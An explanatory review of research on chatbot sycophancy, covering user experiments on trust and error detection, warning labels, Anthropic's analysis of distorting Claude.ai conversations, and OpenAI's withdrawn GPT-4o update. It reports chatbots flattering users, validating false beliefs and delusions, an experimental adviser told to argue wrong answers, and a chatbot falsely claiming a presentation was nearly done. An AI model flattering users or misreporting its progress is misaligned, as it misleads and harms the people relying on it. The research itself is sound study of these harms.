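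Participants still rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. With 24 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but the difference in results was large.

When the researchers asked in an interview whether the chatbots had differed, half of the participants said they had noticed no difference. Another five had noticed differences unrelated to sycophancy, such as the formatting or the depth of explanation. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy, so 71% missed it.

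Participants could see poor results by displaying performance scores for their model, and they reported more improvement after using the less sycophantic chatbot. They apparently noticed that one session had gone better but didn't credit the chatbot. Several blamed themselves. One thought they had asked the sycophantic chatbot uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended enough. In these cases, the error was visible and appeared quickly, but it didn't affect trust because users couldn't trace it to the chatbot.

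Even the visible part took some expertise to interpret. In the income data, one group was ten times as large as the other, so a model that put everyone in the larger group would be about 91% accurate but useless. The researchers deliberately didn't say which score to improve, so a novice could mistake a high score for success.

One participant reacted much like the user in the invented example. This person believed that the income model wasn't overfitting, or learning its training data too closely. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The participant ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot low on reliability because it had pointed out a problem they didn't think existed.

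Bo and colleagues probably exaggerated how much harm sycophancy does in ordinary use. They encouraged participants to put their own theories in their questions, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with, and the list of misconceptions made the other chatbot unusually good at correcting them. Fifteen minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot, and some participants named differences only after the interviewer pressed them, so more might have noticed them after a month.

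### Recognising sycophancy when someone asks

People are much better at recognising sycophancy when a questionnaire draws their attention to it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the less sycophantic ones (Cohen's d = 2.32). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. By contrast, the novices in the debugging study were busy with a difficult task, and nobody had told them what to look for.

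Some users look for sycophancy on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how people who commented on ChatGPT's sycophancy had spotted it. Some noticed the superlatives. Others already knew the subject, compared the answer with books, search results or other chatbots, or asked again while pretending to be someone else. These comparisons can reveal a slant in minutes, even on a career choice whose outcome is years away. For example, a woman might find that the chatbot tells her to take a job but tells her imaginary rival to turn it down. But people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their comments don't show how common such checks are.

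Noticing a flattering tone is also different from noticing a wrong answer. Several novices said that an overly agreeable tone in everyday chatbots made them suspicious of the content, yet the novices as a group rated the sycophantic chatbot no lower for reliability. A user who treats flattery as a warning may also distrust a correct answer because it came with a compliment.

Regular AI use seems to reduce the harm from sycophantic chatbots more than it helps people notice the sycophancy. Bo and colleagues scored participants' beliefs about the programs from −100 (confidently wrong) to 100 (confidently right). The sycophantic chatbot lowered the final score by about 22 points among people who used AI less often, but by only about 4 among frequent users. Frequent users were no more likely to notice that the chatbot was sycophantic. Both of these groups were tiny, but Conlon and Schwardmann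 also found that frequent users took more account of the information in a sycophantic chatbot's advice. In that experiment, the chatbot's effect on decisions showed no trend over ten tasks, so an hour of practice apparently didn't change how people used it.

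## Revealing errors and measuring trust afterwards

Users often can't see a chatbot's errors, but an experimenter can point them out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an AI adviser five times and showed some of them the correct answer after each conversation. The people who saw the answers came to rely less on an adviser that kept being wrong. Among people who never saw them, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

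### Five conversations with a good or bad adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. Every question had two options, and participants in the student experiments got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

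They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The share of people who switched to its answer in that conversation shows how much they still relied on it.

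| Experiment | Final question | Correct answers shown | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

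The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ran at different times, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. The third, with 420 students, removed this problem by randomly assigning who saw the correct answers. It also made the adviser's job much harder, because the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always had to talk them out of that answer. Without feedback, the adviser with the bad record did slightly better than the one with the good record, but the difference could easily be chance.

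People relied heavily on the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it had proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. A good record raised this to 90%, which wasn't a significant increase. In the first experiment, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the answers, persuasion didn't change systematically. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it rather than gain it.

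That describes most of the data well, but the third experiment also contains evidence that reliance can rise. Among students whose adviser was always right, 67% of those who saw this confirmed gave up a confident answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Reliance may seem unable to rise only because it usually starts near its maximum.

### Why 61% still followed an adviser that had failed four times

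Four revealed errors in a row should be enough to destroy trust in an adviser. Suppose a student is 95% sure that the adviser is right nine times out of ten, and allows a 5% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. The probability of four straight errors is 1 in 10,000 if the adviser is that accurate and 1 in 16 if it is no better than a coin toss. After seeing them, she should be about 97% sure that it is no better than a coin toss.

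Yet 61% of the students in the first experiment took its advice in the fifth conversation. The researchers calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure of their answers to the final question. The adviser therefore moved roughly 21 students in 100 beyond chance, compared with about 50 in the group that never saw the correct answers. By this rough comparison, the four errors removed more than half of its influence.

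The adviser's remaining influence probably came from its arguments. Its success rate had fallen to 35% by the fourth conversation, on questions the students felt sure about, and recovered when they reached a question they were unsure about. People who know little about a question can't easily refute a fluent explanation, even from a source they have learned to distrust. This is discouraging because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

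The third experiment compared conversations with hints, in which the assistant only claimed that a particular answer was correct. Hints persuaded far fewer people, but they also lost influence when their errors were revealed. When people received feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. People seem able to learn how often an adviser is right without having any rapport with it.

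A good record helped human advisers less than it helped software. In the fourth experiment, some people got advice from other participants, and 51% followed an adviser who had been right every time, compared with 45% for one who had been right half the time. The human advisers often explained correct answers badly, which may be why a good record helped them less. Another possibility is that people expect software to behave consistently and so take its record more seriously. If so, a revealed error should reduce trust in a chatbot more than it would reduce trust in a friend.

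### Noticing an error without blaming the adviser

Students who never saw the correct answers still caught some of the adviser's mistakes. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the correct answer, but only 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Catching these mistakes didn't make them trust the adviser less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

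A user may therefore reject a chatbot's bad suggestion one day and trust the chatbot as much as before the next. She may need someone else to confirm that she was right before she trusts it less.

Students' judgments of the adviser were more sensitive to its quality than their decisions to follow it. In the second experiment, students estimated that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer errors than the other two, although they followed all three equally often. In the first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow their adviser's recommendations in a real situation. The rating was 2.5 out of 7 among those whose adviser had been wrong four times, compared with 4.1 among those whose adviser had always been right. Most students in the first group had nevertheless just followed their adviser's advice, which a developer could not infer from the 2.5 rating alone.

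The timing of the questions explains some of this gap. The students rated the adviser after the fifth conversation, when they had seen the correct answer to the fifth question. Some had switched to the adviser's answer, learned that it was wrong again and rated the adviser lower. Others may have distrusted the adviser but switched anyway because its argument seemed good. Either way, researchers who want to know whether revealed errors protect users have to measure reliance.

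The students also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. Those who had seen it fail repeatedly thought honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) were about equally likely explanations. Similarly, a user who discovers a sycophantic chatbot's mistake learns that the answer was wrong, but not that the chatbot gave it because she seemed to want it.

### Accuracy varied, but flattery did not

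These experiments varied how often the adviser was right and whether people found out. The researchers didn't assign some participants to a flattering adviser and others to a plain one, so the results can't show whether flattery protects a chatbot's reputation when its errors are revealed.

The errors were also only partly like a sycophantic chatbot's. Of the four false answers that the always-wrong adviser defended, two were mistakes the student had already made, which resembles sycophancy, and two contradicted a correct answer, which is close to the opposite. The drop in reliance reflects both kinds of error. Errors that the user shared might reduce her reliance less, since she would have to admit that she was wrong too. They might also reduce it more, if she had asked because she wanted someone to catch them.

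Each experiment took one sitting, and participants earned nothing for correct answers and were shown the right ones within minutes. In real life, people usually find out more slowly and less clearly whether advice was right. But students have little reason to care about a question on billiard balls, and someone who lost money on a chatbot's advice might take four errors more seriously.

Jones and colleagues had a language model label transcripts of 3,563 conversations for 14 features, including flattery, defined as complimenting the participant's intelligence or reasoning. Chatbots flattered participants in about 33% of their conversations and human advisers in about 3%. When a chatbot disagreed with a participant, flattery was the feature most consistently associated with the participant changing their mind.

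Flattery was associated with 1.55 times the odds of persuasion when considered alone, and 1.83 times after accounting for the other labelled features. If 70 in 100 people would have switched without flattery, these odds ratios would correspond to about 78 and 81 switching with it.

But the chatbot might also have complimented people, with replies such as "You're spot on!", because they were already starting to agree with its answer. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the chatbot's first message and adjusted for several features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. The odds ratio was then 2.49, which corresponds to about 85 people in 100 on the same assumption. Flattery was the only feature of the chatbot's first message that predicted success.

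This makes it harder to explain the association as merely a response to agreement, but a user who begins hesitantly might still receive more compliments and be easier to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, and the human coders who tested the labels agreed only moderately about what counted as flattery. The researchers say that establishing a causal effect would require random assignment. Such an experiment would still measure only persuasion during a conversation. A compliment could help a chatbot persuade a user and also make her angrier when she learns that the chatbot was wrong.

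### An early test with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave half of 100 participants standard ChatGPT and the other half a version built to agree with whatever they believed. Participants guessed the answer to each of three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, and then gave a final answer. Before the final answer, they had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. They were not allowed to look anything up. Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after every question.

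Of the 50 participants given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 in the sycophantic group. Participants also answered eight questions about trust before and after the task. Their trust scores fell slightly in the sycophantic group and rose in the standard group.

People wanted something different here than in the experiments where users rated agreeable chatbots higher, which helps explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Someone who asks when Napoleon died has no use for a chatbot that repeats her guess, but someone who asks about a quarrel may want support as well as advice. Carro also acknowledges that the chatbot's sycophancy was extremely obvious, and the study compared this chatbot with a version that could simply give the answer.

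The most informative comparison is between people who saw the correct answers and people who didn't. Each subgroup had about 25 people, and 13 of those who saw the answers kept following the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 16 of those who didn't. Participants seem to have given up on the chatbot mainly because they noticed that it was agreeing with them. Seeing its errors seems to have added little, but the subgroups are far too small to rule out a substantial effect.

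Of the 16 who kept following the chatbot without seeing the answers, 15 said that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 attributed this to its habit of agreeing with them. Carro counted all 16 as showing trust because they had used the chatbot and then given the answer it gave. But a chatbot that echoes users usually gives the answer they started with, so a participant who consulted it, thought it was useless and kept her own guess would also count as trusting it.

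Many participants also blamed the experiment's setup rather than AI in general. When Carro asked whether they would keep using language models, most said yes, and 38% specified different conditions, such as the standard version of ChatGPT or a prompt that didn't ask the model to consider their beliefs. They had lost trust in this chatbot but still trusted the product it was built from. Users outside the study can't make that distinction so easily, because the chatbot that flatters them is the standard version.

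### Telling users that the chatbot flatters them

A company could warn users in advance that its chatbot tends to agree with them, instead of revealing errors one by one. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*). The chatbot had the same instructions as the agreeing one in Cheng and colleagues' earlier live experiment.

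One group saw no label, while the others saw one in a banner that stayed above the chat. The mildest label disclosed only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect on any measure. The second added the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being. The table shows the effects of the two stronger labels compared with no label, in Cohen's d.

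| Measure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Return intention | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who read a label saying the chatbot might be flattering them trusted it a little less and were a little less keen to return. In the earlier experiment, people's intention to return was 0.31 higher for the chatbot that took their side than for the one that blamed them. If that difference also applies here, the labels would remove between a third and a half of it. So even with a label, most people who would have wanted to return probably still do.

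The warning labels didn't reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and so could give people a false sense of protection.

The difference between perception and influence is less clear than this suggests. The harsher label changed people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 and performance trust by 0.11. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the second is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. For the belief about being in the right, the margins of error for both labels extend to about 0.2, so a useful effect is still possible. The evidence that labels don't help is strongest for the harsher label's effect on willingness to make amends,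 where any improvement is probably below 0.1.

Neither label changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. The researchers think sycophancy may work partly through these feelings, which a warning about accuracy doesn't address. They also suggest that people may accept that chatbots generally flatter users but doubt that the one they are using is flattering them. The banner said that the chatbot "may" agree when the user is wrong, so users who think they are right can read it and feel reassured.

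This is a weaker test than revealing an error. The label described a tendency, and participants never learned whether they had been wrong. They also rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. After a month, they might have stopped noticing the label, or remembered it when a friend told them they had behaved badly. The experiment can't show which.

### A warning that did reduce influence

A warning can make people resist a chatbot when the warning gives them a reason to argue. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party.

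Without a warning, the conversation weakened the belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it weakened the belief by 0.86 points, or 28% less. People who had read this warning wrote more and argued more, and they became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

The warning about party bias made the chatbot seem like an opponent, while a warning about sycophancy makes it seem too much on the user's side. Few people argue with someone who takes their side, and to resist a sycophantic chatbot, users would have to argue against themselves. This difference is a plausible reason why the party-bias warning worked and the sycophancy warning mostly didn't, although the experiments also differed in topic and in how they measured influence.

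The political warning is also a poor model for protecting users, because a warning that lowers trust in general makes people resist good advice as well as bad. ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists hold and had instructions to stay truthful, so the warning mainly helped people keep their misconceptions.

Users are better off if they adjust for how sycophantic the chatbot is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly logical users who suspect that their chatbot may be sycophantic but don't know by how much. On average, they learn roughly how sycophantic it is from the conversation, and they end up confident in a false belief much less often than users who suspect nothing, though some still do. They quickly recognise a very sycophantic chatbot and become sceptical of it, but a moderately sycophantic one is harder to recognise.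 Since real people are less logical than simulated ones, the simulation probably overstates how much a warning would help them.

### Losing trust without leaving

Even when users lose trust after an error, they may keep using the chatbot. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments couldn't stop, because they had to complete five conversations. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured use more directly, by asking people how much they would pay for the chance to use an AI diagram generator in a task that could earn them money. People who had seen it make one error bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five.

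Each additional error lowered the average bid by about a cent and a half. People valued the tool 22% less with five errors than with one, but they were still willing to pay for it. Errors on easy tasks didn't put them off more than errors on hard ones, though failing at something easy might seem more alarming.

Similarly, people who lose trust in their own chatbots rarely report using them less. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. While 31% described a significant loss of trust and another 20% a minor one, only two participants reported using these tools less. Another participant had become "a bit suspicious" but was using ChatGPT as much as before. These are self-reports, so some participants may have cut down without noticing or mentioning it.

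Some people rely on a chatbot they trust less than the alternative. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more but used AI more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One knew that AI makes mistakes and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Finding another mistake wouldn't much change how often this student used AI, because they had never chosen it for its accuracy.

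Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, offer a broader explanation. They followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all daily chatbot users, through video diaries and long interviews in their homes and offices. Many felt that AI had made them more capable by helping them finish tasks, organise their thoughts, understand their emotions or deal with other people. The researchers call this a perceived gain in agency, the ability to act on the world around them, and found that it often outweighed even serious errors.

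A business owner referred to as Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the presentation was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make it herself. She was furious but never considered giving up the chatbot. She also credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered much more than a lost evening.

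Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and found out late in the conversation that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Under the usual model of trust in machines, people trust a machine more after it performs well and less after it fails, so Sal should have become more careful. Instead, he had decided that the chatbot was worth having even though it was unreliable.

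It can be sensible to keep using a chatbot after losing some trust in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot saves someone 20 minutes on nine tasks out of ten but loses her an hour on the tenth, for a net saving of two hours. If she then discovers that it fails on two tasks in ten, her estimate of its error rate doubles and her trust should fall, but she still saves 40 minutes and has good reason to continue. She loses time (40 minutes) only when it fails on three. Her stated trust would fall with each discovery, while her use could stay the same until the third failure and then stop.

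This calculation goes wrong if she counts benefits she feels but doesn't actually get. Beacock and colleagues warn that some perceived gains may be illusory, and flattery is an obvious way to produce them. Sheilagh, a musician early in her career, said her chatbot reminded her of her good qualities and seemed invested in her growth. She may really have gained confidence that helped her work. But a wrong answer about a booking contract wouldn't count against that benefit, and if the praise was undeserved, she might not find out for years.

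Some users also blame themselves for the chatbot's failures. Lila kept asking ChatGPT to revise the same work email, wasted her time and then berated herself for it. People who doubted their own judgement before they used AI were more likely to react this way. Reassurance may matter most to these users, and revealing an error to them could lower their trust in themselves instead of in the chatbot.

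### What users do instead of quitting

Users who discover that their chatbot flatters them can do several things short of giving it up. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some Reddit users changed their settings to demand criticism, or asked questions in a way that hid the answer they hoped for. One had learned to skip past the compliments to the content. Others moved to a rival chatbot, or kept using AI for practical tasks but stopped confiding in it.

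These reactions would look different in a company's data. Someone who changes her settings may use the chatbot more because it now suits her better. Someone who stops asking for personal advice but still uses it to write code might send only slightly fewer messages, although she has lost trust in the area where sycophancy does the most harm. To detect this loss of trust, a study would have to measure reliance separately for each kind of task after revealing an error.

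Switching can also be temporary. Teddy, a salesman in the study by Beacock and colleagues, moved to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck on a problem. DeepSeek solved it at once, but ChatGPT remained his default. He judged each use by how likely an error was and how serious the consequences would be, so a failure at one task didn't have to affect his decision to use the chatbot for the next.

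But the interviews can't show how common it is for people to keep using a chatbot after a serious error, because the researchers recruited people who were using one every day in the spring of 2025. Anyone who had given up on chatbots the winter before because of flattering advice would not have qualified.

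## Reading ratings, complaints and regret from deployed chatbots

Data from deployed chatbots should be a better guide to whether a preference for flattery lasts, because users, unlike most participants in experiments, live with the consequences of the advice and can quit whenever they like. But a company hears mainly from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, complain in public or keep coming back, and these groups can want quite different things.

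### Grading 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgements that weren't really her own (value judgement distortion), or act in ways that didn't fit her values (action distortion). A transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion.

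To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger one graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a user who fears she has a rare disease because of some common symptoms. A reply that confirms her diagnosis without caveats has severe potential for reality distortion, while one that explains that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor has none.

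More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of the human grader's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the analysis of ratings depends on the distinction between mild and moderate.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgement distortion, and one in 6,000 for action distortion. The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

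These categories overlap with sycophancy but are broader. Sycophantic validation was the most common source of potential reality distortion. In the other two categories, Claude mostly judged people in the user's life or wrote complete messages for the user to send, usually at the user's request. Writing a requested text to a user's ex, for example, doesn't necessarily involve flattery.

### Ratings above the baseline

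For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than this in all three categories, and the pattern was consistent across topics. Because the overall rate was already so high, the difference can't be more than about 20 percentage points.

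Part of the lead may come from timing. The share of thumbs-up ratings for all conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Conversations with potential for distortion also became more common, especially after May 2025, so they came disproportionately from months with higher ratings overall. But the researchers compared them with a single baseline for the whole period. The overall thumbs-up share averaged about 82.9% from June to October 2025, so if all of these conversations came from those months, timing could account for roughly 3 points of the lead.

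People who ask a chatbot to take their side may also give high ratings regardless of its reply. Still, if users had noticed the potential for distortion and disliked it, they should have given lower ratings, and they didn't.

The researchers also tested whether topics became more popular in months when more of their conversations had potential for distortion. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that users come back for such conversations. The highest-risk personal topics became both more popular and riskier over the year, and any two things that rise together will correlate. The researchers also measured popularity as a topic's share of rated conversations, which doesn't show whether anyone returned.

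Users' approval of distorting answers doesn't necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distortion, then selected the answers that scored highest on a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting from a larger pool didn't much change the share of distorting answers, so this preference model neither discouraged distortion nor rewarded it as strongly as the thumbs ratings would suggest.

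### Regret after acting on the advice

Users who showed signs of having already adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Ratings were well below the baseline when users showed signs of distorted value judgements or of having acted against their own values.

Two groups of about 50 conversations each show the difference. In one group, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or similar stories, for example that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Most kept believing and expressed no regret, even though the consequences included lost money and social isolation.

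In the other group, users had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, ex-partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, particularly when the other person rejected or blocked them. A typical reaction was "I should have listened to my own intuition", though the quotations come from a model's summary and aren't users' exact words.

The most likely reason for the difference is outcome feedback. When a user sends an ex a message the chatbot wrote and the ex blocks them, the ex is reacting to the chatbot's own words, often while the user's chat is still open. A user who thinks her relatives are spying on her rarely gets such clear feedback. If they deny it or stop speaking to her, she can take that as further proof, and the chatbot may agree. This matches the controlled experiments, in which people relied less on a bad adviser only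 after someone had shown them its errors.

The low ratings after distorted actions are weaker evidence about users in general than they seem. According to Anthropic's summary, users tend to rate these conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them. But the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Suppose 100 people send a message that a chatbot wrote, 90 are happy with the result and never mention it again, and ten come back to complain. The ten are much easier to detect than the 90, so we can't infer from their ratings how the whole group felt.

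The method also misses a lot of regret, because it examines each conversation separately. Someone who realises after six months that she shouldn't have left her partner is unlikely to reopen the old chat and say so. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted actions in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) and signs of adopted false beliefs in about 720 (0.048%). They consider these figures lower bounds.

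Even so, the closest thing to a delayed rating in these data is a thumbs-down from someone who has sent her message and seen how the recipient reacted. She might well have given the draft a thumbs-up if she had rated it before sending it.

### Who presses the button

The few users who rate their conversations may not be typical of all users. According to Anthropic, people are more likely to give feedback when a conversation was notably helpful or notably bad, so the ratings probably overrepresent both kinds of conversation.

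A chatbot's approval rate can depend heavily on which users press the rating buttons. In an invented example, 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 2,000 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied users press a button, the company receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44%. If most of the dissatisfied users close the app instead and only 0.5% of them press a button, the company receives 80 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and the approval rate is 89%, even though 80% of users are satisfied in both cases.

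The mix of people who rate can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer users send feedback about basic failures, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. Ratings of software conversations did become a smaller part of the data. The approval rate could therefore rise because Claude's code crashes less often, even if people like its relationship advice no more than before.

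Rating a conversation on Claude.ai also sends its full text anonymously to Anthropic. Someone who has just described the end of her marriage may not want to share the conversation, especially if she is embarrassed about following the advice. Ratings could therefore miss regret where sycophancy is most common. In later data from Anthropic, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all conversations seeking guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships.

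### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, test users gave it good ratings. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI doesn't blame them alone.

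OpenAI's automated tests also looked good before the release, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, and some worried about its tone and style, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers than to the testers' unease and released the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the instructions the model received before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who complained had noticed the difference for themselves.

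In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Some users may have liked the flattery at first and tired of it within days, as this account suggests, but OpenAI hasn't published any ratings from the same users before and after they got used to the model. It also gave no figures for the test users' reactions, so we don't know how much they liked the update.

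The users who preferred the new version in the test and the users who complained about it may have been different people. Suppose that 70% of users slightly prefer a new version, 25% don't care and 5% strongly dislike it. The new version would win the test. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so 5% would be 25 million people, more than enough for a public outcry even if nobody changed their mind.

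OpenAI also considered the update a safety problem because the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Withdrawing it might have been right even if most users still preferred it. The episode is good evidence that a short test can miss serious problems with a flattering chatbot, but poor evidence about how long the average user would have gone on liking it.

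### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

A few months later, users were demanding that OpenAI keep GPT-4o, which it had replaced with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users lost access to the older models as soon as they got the new one (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

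OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman quickly promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of its qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

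For some users, this preference clearly outlasted the novelty. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. Many protesters could have been using it for over a year, far longer than participants used any chatbot in the controlled trials.

It is less clear what they had come to prefer. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers coded 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag up to the end of March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship,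 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Each post could count towards two reasons.

Neither study has a category for agreement or flattery. A user who writes that GPT-4o was warm and understanding may miss its warmth, its habit of taking her side, or both, and she may not know which. The difference seems to matter, because in the trials over several weeks the sycophantic chatbot kept its lead while the warm chatbots lost much of theirs.

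Users were partly protesting the loss of choice. Lai found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made demands about rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. About half of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", made such demands. People who had built their work around a model might have protested its sudden removal even if it had been blunt.

What people did after GPT-4o came back should be a better measure of preference than how loudly they protested. By that measure, hardly anyone still wanted it after six months. But the 0.1% figure understates its appeal in several ways:

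- Only paying subscribers could select a model by January 2026, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes. If one user in 20 paid, to take an invented figure, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.
- GPT-4o was no longer the default, so people had to go out of their way to use it.
- From September 2025, ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even when the user had selected GPT-4o, according to Wu. People who valued it for those conversations were no longer reliably getting it.
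- OpenAI says that the feedback on GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style or adjust the warmth. Some people may have switched because the new models had become more like the old one.

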